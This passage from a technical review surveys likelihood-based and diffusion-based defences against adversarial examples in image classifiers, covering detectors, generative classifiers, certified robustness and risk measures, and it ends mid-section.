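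The detection tests used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in the same format. The attacker was weak, knowing neither the classifier nor the defence, and ran the one-step attack on a substitute network. Samangouei and colleagues tested attackers with full knowledge only against the repair function. In those tests, one MNIST classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 0.3 with searches of 200 steps, and 94.7% with 25 steps. They attribute the resistance to the difficulty of passing gradients back through the whole search. But longer searches also produce better copies, and the comparison does not separate that effect from the effect of gradients that are harder to use.

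### One detector per class, trained against attacks

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, bring the attacker into the training of the detector. They published the method in 2020 under the name GAT, for generative adversarial training. It trains K detectors, one per class. Detector h_k should return 1 for clean images of class k and 0 for images of other classes, even after an attacker has altered those images to resemble class k. Its parameters minimise the sum of two averages:

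- over clean images x of class k: loss( h_k(x), 1 )
- over images x of all other classes: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( h_k(x + δ), 0 )

PGD searches for the maximum in the second average. The training perturbs only the images of other classes, whereas ordinary adversarial training perturbs every image. The training therefore offers no protection against an attacker who wants the system to reject genuine images of class k.

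Yin and colleagues started from a narrower objective, in which the altered image also had to make the classifier choose label k, and then dropped this condition. The worst permitted change is at least as bad for the detector as the worst one that also fools the classifier, so a detector with a low loss on the wider problem also has a low loss on the narrower one. Without the condition, the objective does not depend on the classifier's outputs.

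The detectors do not compute a likelihood, but Yin and colleagues read their outputs as unnormalised densities. If z_k(x) is the logit of detector k, they set:

p(x, k) = exp( z_k(x) ) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(z_k(x)) over all classes and all possible images. Nobody can compute it, but it is the same for every image and class. Comparing two logits therefore amounts to comparing two joint probabilities, and a threshold on the logit is a threshold on p(x, k).

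The argument for this reading comes from GANs. The altered images of other classes correspond to the generator's output, and the detector learns to distinguish them from real images of class k. With no limit on the changes, the altered images would in theory match the real ones, and the detector would give the same value everywhere. The perturbation budget prevents this and lets the detector keep some information about density. Yin and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data in one and two dimensions. They also found that altering images to raise a detector's output gradually produced recognisable features of its class.

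GAT and plain density estimation lower the score in different places. A PixelCNN learns by raising the likelihood of its training images. Because probabilities add up to one, likelihood must then fall elsewhere, but training does not ensure that it falls at the points an attacker would choose. GAT searches for those points and trains the detector to give them low scores. The dog detector, for instance, trains on pictures of cats and other classes that PGD has altered to raise the current detector's score as much as possible. This should make the detector more reliable inside the perturbation budget, but the training objective does little to constrain the score farther away. On MNIST, the detector for zeros trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 had an AUC of 0.9996 under attacks with that budget. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 5, its AUC was 0.964, compared with 0.996 for a detector trained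 on such attacks.

There are two ways to use the detectors:

- **Integrated detection:** an ordinary classifier picks label k, and the system accepts the image if z_k(x) ≥ T. This is generative-model detection.
- **Generative detection:** the label is the class whose detector has the largest logit, and the system refuses the image if that logit is below T. Here the detectors have replaced the classifier, so this version is closer to likelihood rejection.

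Yin and colleagues tested integrated detection against an attacker who knew everything about the system. The attack first changes an image until the classifier mislabels it. It then tries to raise the largest logit among the detectors for the wrong classes, and goes back to attacking the classifier whenever the label becomes correct again. On MNIST, integrated detection caught every adversarial example from an attack on the classifier alone, but the combined attack was much more effective, so testing only against an attacker unaware of the detectors would have been misleading.

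Under direct attack, all ten MNIST detectors separated clean images of their own class from altered images of other classes with AUCs above 0.994 at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the AUCs ranged from 0.950 to 0.993 at a budget of 2/255, and from 0.789 for cats to 0.955 for cars at 8/255. Yin and colleagues chose the CIFAR-10 models by their performance on the test set, so these AUCs may be too high.

More attack steps did not change the results much. For example, the aeroplane detector's AUC at 8/255 was 0.923 under 40 steps and 0.920 under 500. The attack settings mattered more for another detector, which Yin and colleagues had trained at a budget of 2/255 with a step size of 1/255. Its AUC fell from 0.997 under ten steps of size 0.5/255 to 0.885 under forty steps of size 0.1/255, which shows why the check was necessary. A detector trained with the smaller step size of 0.5/255 did not show this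 drop.

Yin and colleagues also measured how much an attacker had to change images for the generative version to accept and mislabel nearly all of them, with a threshold that refused 5% of clean images. The average change had an ℓ2 length of 5.65 on MNIST, compared with 3.68 for the strongest earlier detector, and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.1. They warn that these averages are imprecise because the smallest change is hard to find. On CIFAR-10, the generative version had about the same error rate under attack as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which does not refuse any images. Yin and colleagues support what they call performance guarantees with failed attacks rather than a proof, and other researchers later attacked GAT with methods designed for it.

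### Following the gradient of the density

Diffusion models provide a different quantity to threshold, the gradient ∇ₓ log p(x). It has one number per pixel value, and together these give the direction in which the image's likelihood would increase fastest, and how fast. The diffusion literature calls this gradient the "score", which is different from a detector's score s(x). A diffusion model learns the gradient directly, at many levels of added noise, because removing the noise requires it.

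Earlier researchers had noticed that the gradient tends to be longer for adversarial images than for natural ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, confirmed this on ImageNet, but found that the lengths overlapped heavily and depended on the noise level. They therefore average the gradient over many noise levels t:

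S(x) = average over t between 0 and T of ∇ₓ log p_t(x)

Here p_t is the distribution of images after the addition of noise at level t. The average S(x) is the expected perturbation score, and the detector built on it, EPS-AD, works as follows:

1. The program adds noise to the input at each of the lowest 20 levels (on CIFAR-10) or 50 levels (on ImageNet) out of 1,000.
2. A diffusion model that others have already trained estimates the gradient for each noisy version, and the program averages the results.
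3. The program does the same for a reference set of n natural images x₁, …, xₙ.
4. It measures the distance between S(x) and the reference vectors, and flags the input if the distance is too large.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel k(a, b), a measure of the similarity of two vectors:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k( S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ) ) − (2/n) Σᵢ k( S(xᵢ), S(x) ) + k( S(x), S(x) )

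The first term does not depend on the input, and with the usual Gaussian kernel the last term always equals 1. Only the middle term varies between inputs, so the detector flags inputs whose averaged gradients have low average similarity to those of natural images.

Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem for Gaussian data. In a one-pixel version, where clean values have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient at x is (μ − x)/σ², so changing x by δ shifts the gradient by −δ/σ². With σ = 0.1 and δ = 4/255, the size of the shift is about 1.6. The gradients of clean values have a standard deviation of 1/σ, or 10, so the shift is too small to detect in one pixel, but it can add up over thousands of them. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would widen the distribution and reduce the shift to about 0.16, which is why EPS-AD uses only the lowest noise levels. The theorem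 does not involve a classifier, so a harmless change with the same pixel values would shift the gradient just as much.

The main experiments used five-step attacks with ε = 4/255. On CIFAR-10, EPS-AD had an AUC of at least 0.999 against each of seven attacks. The table gives AUCs on ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues protected a ResNet-50. The Mahalanobis detector, an older method, measures distances between the classifier's own features and learns from adversarial examples.

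| Attack | Mahalanobis | Length of gradient, one noise level | Length of S(x) | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.977 | 0.897 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Iterative attack, ℓ∞ | 0.984 | 0.721 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| Iterative attack, ℓ2 | 0.983 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 1.000 |
| One-step attack, ℓ2 | 0.872 | 0.883 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| AutoAttack | 0.952 | 0.915 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

Averaging over noise levels helped against most of the attacks, but switching from the length of S(x) to the full comparison made a large difference against both ℓ2 attacks. Zhang and colleagues explain that the length discards the direction of the vector. The full comparison also adds a trained component, because in practice they replace the Gaussian kernel with a neural network. They use another group's method, which learns a kernel from samples of the two distributions it must distinguish. The diffusion model needs no adversarial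 examples, but the kernel may need them, and part of the near-perfect result may depend on the kernel's training data.

The AUCs also come from only 500 natural and 500 adversarial images. Even if a detector refused none of 500 natural images, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%. More importantly, the attacks targeted only the classifier. AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, adapts its own settings during the search but does not take the detector into account, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as adaptive.

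*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a more recent detector that shares a co-author, Feng Liu, with EPS-AD, does not use diffusion gradients. It takes features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and tests whether those of a batch of incoming images differ from those of a set of clean images in spread and in response to added noise. The method contains no generative model and judges whole batches rather than single images, so it belongs to neither family of defences. Zhou and colleagues also cite work by others as showing that a diffusion-based detector is vulnerable to adaptive attacks that use diffusion models.

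### What the detectors require

The detectors differ in their training data and running costs as well as in how their developers tested them.

| Detector | Adversarial examples in training | Work for one image | Attacker in the detection tests knew of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN p-value (Song and colleagues) | None | One pass through the PixelCNN | No |
| Defense-GAN (Samangouei and colleagues) | None | A gradient search from each starting code | No |
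| GAT (Yin and colleagues) | Yes, throughout | One extra network for integrated detection; all K for generative detection | Yes |
| EPS-AD (Zhang and colleagues) | None for the diffusion model; the kernel may need them | 20 or 50 passes through the diffusion model | No |

Detection with a PixelCNN is much faster than repair. All the pixel values are known, so the model can score them in parallel, whereas repair has to choose each value before moving on to the next. PixelDefend repaired about 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card. Defense-GAN took 0.14 seconds for a single search of 50 steps on an MNIST-sized image and 0.17 seconds for ten searches in parallel. The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so the 400 steps used in some of the detection tests would take more than a second.

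GAT's main burden is the number of networks it needs. Yin and colleagues found that generative detection on CIFAR-10 ran about ten times slower than an ordinary classifier, and estimated that training would be about 2.7 times slower than ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet, they trained detectors only for dogs. A full system for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 1,000 detectors, unless the detectors shared some computation, which Yin and colleagues leave for future work.

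### Separate errors and unchanged labels

Li and colleagues object to add-on detectors because a separately trained model has no direct information about the classifier's errors. The p-values readily reveal random noise, for instance, but the ResNet still labelled 87% of the test images correctly under noise of up to 8/255. A detector that rejects such images therefore mostly rejects ones the classifier could handle. Missing an attack is more dangerous. A change that exploits a peculiarity of the classifier without making the image less likely gives the detector no basis for rejecting it.

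GAT reduces this mismatch by making the decision depend on the label. When the classifier labels a cat as a dog, the system uses the dog detector, whereas a PixelCNN gives the picture the same p-value under either label. However, the CIFAR-10 detectors were less separate from the classifier than the design suggests, because Yin and colleagues saved time by starting each one as a copy of the part of an ordinary classifier that computes the logit for its class. The detectors may have kept some of that classifier's features, along with the weaknesses of those features.

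Song and colleagues argue that because the PixelCNN and the classifier have independent parameters, the changes that raise the likelihood have little to do with the changes that cause an error, so an attacker will struggle to achieve both. But independence does not ensure that the two goals conflict. If the directions of these changes are at right angles, a small step along their sum makes progress towards both goals, since neither part undoes the other. The attacker faces a conflict only when the directions oppose each other.

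The clearer benefit of a separate detector is that it leaves the labels of accepted images unchanged, whereas repair and fully generative classifiers both reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It may also work for more than one classifier. When Zhang and colleagues switched to adversarial images made for a ResNet-101, the AUC of EPS-AD stayed at 0.9998 or higher. The Mahalanobis detector depends on a classifier's features, and its AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.770 under PGD.

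Refusing images still reduces accuracy if some of them were correctly labelled. Yin and colleagues found that integrated detection could match the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on clean images, but only with a threshold so lenient that it accepted many more attacked images that had been mislabelled.

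## Why high likelihood does not guarantee a correct label

A likelihood threshold can stop an attack only if the images that the classifier mislabels have low likelihoods. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case in which a generative model does not guarantee this, however close it comes to the real distribution. The paper also reports related failures in models of real photographs.

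### A nearly perfect model that an attacker can fool

The constructed case has two equally common classes of points in d dimensions. The points lie in three regions centred on the origin: a ball of radius 1, a thin shell from radius 1 to radius 1 + Δ, and a distant shell from radius 2 to radius 3. A share λ₁ of class 0 lies in the ball and the rest in the thin shell. A share λ₂ of class 1 lies in the ball and the rest in the distant shell. Each class is spread evenly within each region it occupies.

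The model describes class 1 perfectly, and its only error is to spread class 0 evenly over the ball and the thin shell together. Suppose d = 1,000, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 10⁻³ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁶. In so many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. The inner ball therefore makes up only 1.1⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴², of the volume within radius 1.1, and the model assigns it only that share of class 0's probability.

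| | Inner ball | Thin shell | Distant shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0, real share | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Class 0, share in the model | 4 × 10⁻⁴² | almost 1 | 0 |
| Class 1, real share and share in the model | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.999999 |

Inside the ball, class 0 is 1,000 times as common as class 1 in the true distribution, but under the model class 1 is about 2.5 × 10³⁵ times as common as class 0. The model therefore labels every point in the ball as class 1. This hardly affects clean accuracy, because only 0.05% of all points are class 0 points in the ball, and the model labels all the others correctly.

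The error hardly shows in the usual measure of fit either. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log p − log q over points drawn from p, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For the real distribution p and the model q, with natural logarithms:

KL(q‖p) ≤ ½ log( 1/(1 − λ₁) ) ≈ 0.0005

KL(p‖q) ≤ ½ λ₁ d log(1 + Δ) ≈ 0.048

The factor ½ appears because the model is wrong about only one of the two classes. Even the larger value is less than 0.0001 bits per dimension, whereas researchers usually compare image models to the nearest hundredth of a bit.

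Yet an attacker can fool this model on nearly half the data. Class 0 points in the thin shell make up 49.95% of all points, and the model labels every one correctly and with certainty. Each lies within 0.1 of the ball. If the attacker moves such a point into the ball, its real label is still class 0 with a probability of 99.9%, but the model labels it class 1. The model's density at the point also rises, by the same factor of about 2.5 × 10³⁵. Any rule that rejects points with low likelihood will therefore accept the altered point if it accepted the original.

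Smaller tolerances don't remove the problem. Fetaya and colleagues prove that for any limits on the attacker's change, the model's uncertainty and the two divergences, a similar example exists in some number of dimensions, with more than a third of the data open to attack. This is possible because a good generative model can make confident mistakes at high density only in a region of tiny volume, but the set of points within a short distance of that region can still be enormous.

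The example disproves a general guarantee, but it does not show that image models fail in this way, since Fetaya and colleagues chose the distribution to make the proof work. It also applies only to rules that reject inputs with low likelihood. The attacked points have a higher density than any point outside the ball, so adding an upper threshold on likelihood would catch them all, though it would also reject the 0.05% of clean points that belong in the ball.

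### What a label is worth in bits

For real images, the trouble starts with the training objective. Maximum likelihood training of a generative classifier minimises the average of −log p(x, y), which splits into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The negative log-likelihood of an image and its label is the sum of two parts. The first measures how well the model predicts the image, and the second how well it predicts the label from the image. If a model ignores the label and gives each of C classes the same probability, the second part is log C. With ten classes, this is 2.3 nats (units of the natural logarithm) or 3.3 bits. The first part is about 10,700 bits for a CIFAR-10 image at 3.47 bits per dimension. Learning everything about the label would therefore improve the total by only about 0.03%, or 0.001 bits per dimension. The loss from a confident mistake has no upper limit,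 so a model that spreads probability across classes gives up little likelihood and avoids the risk of a large loss.

The same arithmetic limits what a threshold can detect. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of at least 1 − δ. For this, it is enough that the log-likelihood under the correct label exceeds that under every other label by

log C + log( (1 − δ)/δ )

Fetaya and colleagues calculate that for C = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the gap is "about 6", which is the value in base-10 logarithms (1 + 5). In nats it is about 13.8 (2.3 + 11.5), which is still very small. Their CIFAR-10 detector rejects images above 4.0 bits per dimension, and their most accurate model averages 3.53 on test images. The log-likelihood of an average image would have to fall by about 1,000 nats to cross the threshold, but pairing the image with a wrong label lowers it by only about 14.

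Fetaya and colleagues confirmed this by plotting the likelihoods of test images under the correct label and under the most likely wrong one. The likelihoods under the wrong label were not unusually low, even though the model classified well. This is a problem for the logit rule of deep Bayes, which relies on p(x, y) being unusually low when y is wrong.

### Flow models on digits and photographs

Fetaya and colleagues trained three versions of Glow, a normalizing flow, with one Gaussian distribution per class in the latent space. They trained the base model only to maximise likelihood. For the reweighted model, they divided the image's share of the loss by the number of pixel values, which increased the label's relative weight roughly 3,000 times on CIFAR-10. For the split model, they confined the class information to a few latent dimensions and gave these extra weight.

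| Model | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

On CIFAR-10, the split model was more accurate but used 0.06 more bits per dimension, or about 180 more bits per image, although the label carries only 3.3 bits. Models other than flows have the same problem. Putting extra weight on the label when training PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, raised accuracy from 25.5% under plain likelihood training to 85.8%, but also raised the bits per dimension from 3.05 to 3.34.

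Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the reweighted and split models, which were paired with a detector that rejected low-likelihood images. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack and the boundary attack, which needs no gradients. The boundary attack starts from an image with a wrong label and moves it step by step towards the image under attack, keeping the label wrong at each step.

Each attack had two versions, one that ignored the detector and one that accounted for it. The second version of the Carlini-Wagner attack adds a penalty whenever the likelihood falls below the threshold. The second version of the boundary attack treats refusal as an eleventh class, "non-image", which it must avoid. The boundary attack normally starts from random images, which the detector easily recognises, so the modified version starts from a clean image of the target class.

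The table gives undetected success rates, for ℓ2 budgets of 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255 (about 0.13) on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, reweighted | MNIST, split | CIFAR-10, reweighted | CIFAR-10, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, ignoring the detector | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, modified | 17% | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| Boundary, ignoring the detector | 43% | 36% | 67% | 72% |
| Boundary, modified | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

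Testing with only the Carlini-Wagner attacks would have overstated how well the detector worked. On MNIST, the plain Carlini-Wagner attack fooled both classifiers on every image, but the detector caught at least 99% of the adversarial images. The modified boundary attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image without being detected. A lenient threshold cannot explain this, because the CIFAR-10 detector rejected 21.4% of clean test images, while the MNIST detector rejected none. Li and colleagues had not tried the boundary attack on deep Bayes.

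The modified boundary attack's 0% success rate on MNIST does not mean the models were safe. An attacker with the same budget could use the version that ignores the detector, which got 43% of images past the reweighted model and its detector. The modified attack failed because it is not allowed to pass through any region the detector rejects, even on the way to an image the detector would accept.

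To find out why this restriction mattered on only one dataset, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes. Both images in a pair had the correct label and passed the detector. For 100 values of α between 0 and 1, they computed the likelihood of

x_α = α x₁ + (1 − α) x₀

On MNIST, the likelihood fell sharply between the two images in a pair, and the detector accepted all 100 blends of them for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs, and the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs. The modified boundary attack could therefore move from a picture of one class towards a picture of another without passing through a region of low likelihood.

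Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits were still easy to recognise, and the new model labelled 98% of the images correctly. But it needed 4.58 bits per dimension, up from 1.10, because it also had to model the backgrounds. Its blended images behaved like those of CIFAR-10, so the low accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models was not the cause. This suggests that what matters is how much of an image's variation has nothing to do with its class. An MNIST label determines most of the pixels, whereas the label "cat" leaves open a photograph's pose, lighting and background. Success on MNIST is therefore poor evidence that a likelihood threshold will work on photographs.

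### Unfamiliar images that look more likely than real ones

Ordinary images from another dataset can also receive high likelihoods, not just artificial blends of two photographs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood of the house numbers in SVHN. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images 2.389, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the log-likelihood of SVHN images was about 3,300 bits higher on average, even though they look nothing like the training data.

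The effect also appeared in models trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and tested on handwritten digits, and in models trained on faces and tested on house numbers (SVHN). It was not symmetric, since a model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images. PixelCNNs and VAEs showed the same effect as Glow, so the problem affects the kinds of model used in both PixelDefend's detector and deep Bayes.

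Nalisnick and colleagues examined the two terms of the flow's log-likelihood separately. The latent density ranked SVHN slightly below CIFAR-10, as it should, but the volume term, which accounts for stretching, favoured SVHN by enough to reverse the ranking. SVHN also scored higher in flows whose volume term is the same for every image, so that term cannot be the whole explanation. For these simpler flows, they traced the higher scores to the mean and variance of the pixel values in each dataset and to the curvature of the model. Variance may also help explain the CIFAR-10 blends, because an average of two unrelated photographs usually has less contrast than either.

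*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) addresses the further puzzle of why these models never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign such high likelihood. The paper's explanation is that probability is density multiplied by volume, so a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is thin enough, as happens when images lie close to a surface of few dimensions. Likewise, in the constructed example, the model's density is far higher in the ball than anywhere else, but the ball holds only about one two-millionth of the model's probability. Kamkari and colleagues therefore combine the likelihood with an estimate of the local number of dimensions, and report that this matches or beats the best detectors built on the same models.

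*Resultant* (2024) reviews several explanations but describes the fundamental reasons as unresolved. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that the problem comes from computing likelihood on pixels, not from likelihood itself. They used a diffusion model to compute the likelihood of features that a pre-trained network extracts from an image, and found that this recognised unfamiliar inputs about as well as the best other methods. However, an attacker might imitate the features of another class, as with the VGG16 features in deep Bayes.

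These experiments show that a high likelihood is weak evidence that an image resembles the training data, yet a defence that rejects images below a likelihood threshold relies on that evidence. The experiments do not measure undetected adversarial examples, because they involve no attacker and no CIFAR-10 label is correct for a house number.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Fetaya and colleagues concluded that likelihood-based modelling and robust classification "may fundamentally be at odds with one another". Early tests with better generative models gave mixed results. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) built classifiers from score-based models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. These classifiers had competitive likelihoods and the best accuracy of any generative classifier on CIFAR-10 at the time, but adversarial examples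 still fooled them. Joint energy-based models, which use one network's outputs both as class scores and as unnormalised densities, are still far less robust than adversarially trained networks, according to *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025). To fix this, the paper proposes adding adversarial examples to their training.

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) reported much stronger results. Its starting point is that a picture of a frog should be easier to restore from noise for a model that has been told to expect a frog. For each possible label y, the classifier does the following:

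1. It adds random noise to the image x at some level σₜ, which gives a noisy image xₜ.
2. The diffusion model estimates the original image from xₜ, given the label y. The estimate is h(xₜ, σₜ, y).
3. The classifier computes the squared error between the estimate and x.
4. It repeats this for many noise levels and adds up the errors, with a weight wₜ for each level.

The sum gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

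log p(x|y) ≥ −Σₜ wₜ E‖h(xₜ, σₜ, y) − x‖² + C

Here E is the average over the random noise, and the constant C is the same for every label. The classifier treats the bounds as log-likelihoods and applies Bayes' rule, so it picks the label with the smallest total error. This works as long as the bounds are about equally loose for all labels.

On its own, this classifier labelled 93.55% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 35.94% under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. The full method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), first changes the input slightly to raise its likelihood, much as PixelDefend's repair step does, and then classifies the result. Clean accuracy fell to 89.85%, but accuracy under the ℓ∞ attacks rose to 75.67%, so more than half of RDC's accuracy under these attacks depends on the repair step. RDC also reached 82.03% under ℓ2 attacks, without training on adversarial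 examples.

These figures come from 512 test images, so sampling error alone is nearly four percentage points either way. The attacks are a larger source of doubt, because gradients have to pass through the repair step and the repeated denoising, and the attack with exact gradients was run only on a simplified version of RDC with a single repair step.

Other defences built on diffusion models have lost much of their reported robustness in later tests. DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of 45.83% and points out that such defences are hard to evaluate because they are random and need a lot of computation. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, who developed the testing toolkit DiffBreak, attribute the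 higher early figures to inaccurate gradients and to tests that clean each attacked image only once. Since the cleaning is random, an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until one attempt succeeds.

Randomness also inflated the results of *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), which trained small classifiers on features from a frozen diffusion model. When *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) repeated the test with attacks that average over the randomness, robust accuracy fell substantially. None of these re-evaluations tested RDC, which chooses its label differently. But RDC also has the random noise and long computation that made the earlier attacks unreliable, so its 75.67% is best read as an upper estimate.

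### Certificates for the label

A proof avoids the question of whether the attack was strong enough. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include developers of RDC, first derived a limit on how fast the diffusion classifier's output can change as the image changes. If the correct label leads by a wide enough margin, no small change can overturn it. The limit is too cautious to be of much use, because it guaranteed the label only within an average ℓ2 distance of 0.156 and could never do so beyond 0.39.

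They obtained better guarantees from randomized smoothing. This method classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, then the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, for example, R is about 0.64. Smoothing needs a classifier that copes with noisy images, so Chen and colleagues derived a version of the diffusion bound for images that already contain noise.

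On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier labelled 91.2% of clean images correctly. It provably kept the correct label for 82.2% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. These guarantees hold with high statistical confidence rather than certainty, because the classifier estimates the probabilities from samples. Smoothing explains part of this robustness, since it gave an ordinary classifier 61.0% at 0.25 in earlier work by others. Against the flow models, the boundary attack produced undetected errors on every CIFAR-10 image at a budget of about 0.13, while most of the smoothed classifier's labels are safe at nearly twice that distance. Generative classifiers of photographs can therefore be robust, contrary to what the flow experiments suggested.

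The certificates fall short of the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 used in the RDC tests, since an ℓ2 distance of 0.75 covers every change only up to about 3.5/255 per pixel value. They also take an extreme amount of computation. With 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, certifying one image takes at least a hundred million passes through the network. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) favours generative classifiers because they cope better with changes in the data, but it describes the computation needed to run diffusion-based ones, even without certificates, as "currently impractically high".

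### A robust label and a reliable threshold are different things

Neither RDC nor the certified classifier rejects inputs for low likelihood, so their robustness is not evidence that such a rule would work. As in deep Bayes, their labels depend only on the differences between class scores, whereas a likelihood threshold depends on the scores' overall level.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) found that the overall level of likelihood is unreliable. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood bound to tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The AUC was 0.091, which means the SVHN image had the higher likelihood in about 91% of pairs containing one image from each dataset. The model produced good samples and denoised accurately, but it still had the problem that Nalisnick and colleagues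 found in older models.

Heng and colleagues got better results from other properties of a diffusion model, this time trained on ImageNet. The size of its noise estimates, summed over the noise levels, gave an AUC of 0.856, and the rate at which those estimates change gave 0.965. Both methods compare a new image's value with the usual values for the familiar dataset, so they can reject values that are too high or too low. Like the diffusion-score detectors for adversarial examples, they use the model without relying on its likelihood.

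The certificates do not help a threshold either. An image whose label is certain to stay correct does not need to be refused. The threshold matters for the remaining images, 17.8% at a budget of 0.25, and the certificate does not establish that attacking one of these would lower its likelihood. RDC's repair step also increases the likelihood of every input, so a threshold would have to use the input from before the repair, as with PixelDefend.

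A detector can also work when the labels are not robust at all, as it did against the plain Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST. *HALO* (2025) illustrates how labels and refusals can be attacked separately, using a two-dimensional example in which a classifier refuses points if its highest class probability is below 0.9. Adversarial training on familiar points made the labels robust but left the refusals open to attack. Only training on attacked versions of both familiar and unfamiliar points protected both the labels and the refusals. This example uses class probabilities rather than likelihoods, but a diffusion classifier with a likelihood threshold would face the same two kinds of attack. Testing its labels covers only one of them.

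## Clean accuracy, false alarms and a common score

A defence that can refuse inputs fails when it mislabels an ordinary image, refuses an ordinary image, or accepts and mislabels an attacked one. Papers often report only some of these failures, and on different sets of images. Tramèr combines all three in one measure, so a generative classifier and an add-on detector can be compared even when their clean accuracies differ.

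### Risk with and without an attacker

The risk of a defence f is its error rate on clean images x with correct labels y:

R(f) = E[ 1{ f(x) ≠ y } ]

E is the average over images, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The refusal symbol ⊥ never equals a correct label, so refusing a clean image counts as an error. The robust risk with detection adds an attacker who may make any change up to size ε:

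R_det(f) = E[ max over d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

An image is safe only if the defence accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and either refuses or correctly labels each permitted altered version. Robust accuracy with detection, 1 − R_det(f), is the share of images that are safe. It cannot exceed the share of clean images that the defence accepts and labels correctly, so a defence that refuses every image scores zero.

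Research on selective classification, which studies classifiers that may abstain, usually without an attacker, handles refusals differently. It reports coverage, the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk, the error rate among those inputs. If a classifier accepts nothing, its selective risk is undefined, and *ShiftGuard* (2026) makes a point of never replacing the missing value with zero. Coverage and selective risk together determine the clean risk:

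1 − R(f) = coverage × (1 − selective risk)

Selective risk alone can make a defence look better than it is. Wang's SDIM-logit refused 4.10% of clean CIFAR-10 images, which raised its accuracy on the rest slightly, to 95.64%. But it accepted and correctly labelled only 91.7% of all the clean images (0.959 × 95.64%).

The maximum in the robust risk is inside the average, so the attacker may choose a different attack for each image. If two attacks each succeed on 20% of images, but never on the same ones, the risk is 40%, although a table listing the attacks separately would show 20% for each. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore advise researchers to count successes image by image. They also advise checking that attacks succeed more often as the budget grows. The deep Bayes results for GBZ on MNIST fail this check because the undetected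 success rate was lower at a budget of 0.3 than at 0.2.

### A bound from published rates

Most detector papers do not report the robust risk with detection, but three more common figures are enough to bound it. An image is unsafe only if at least one of the following is true:

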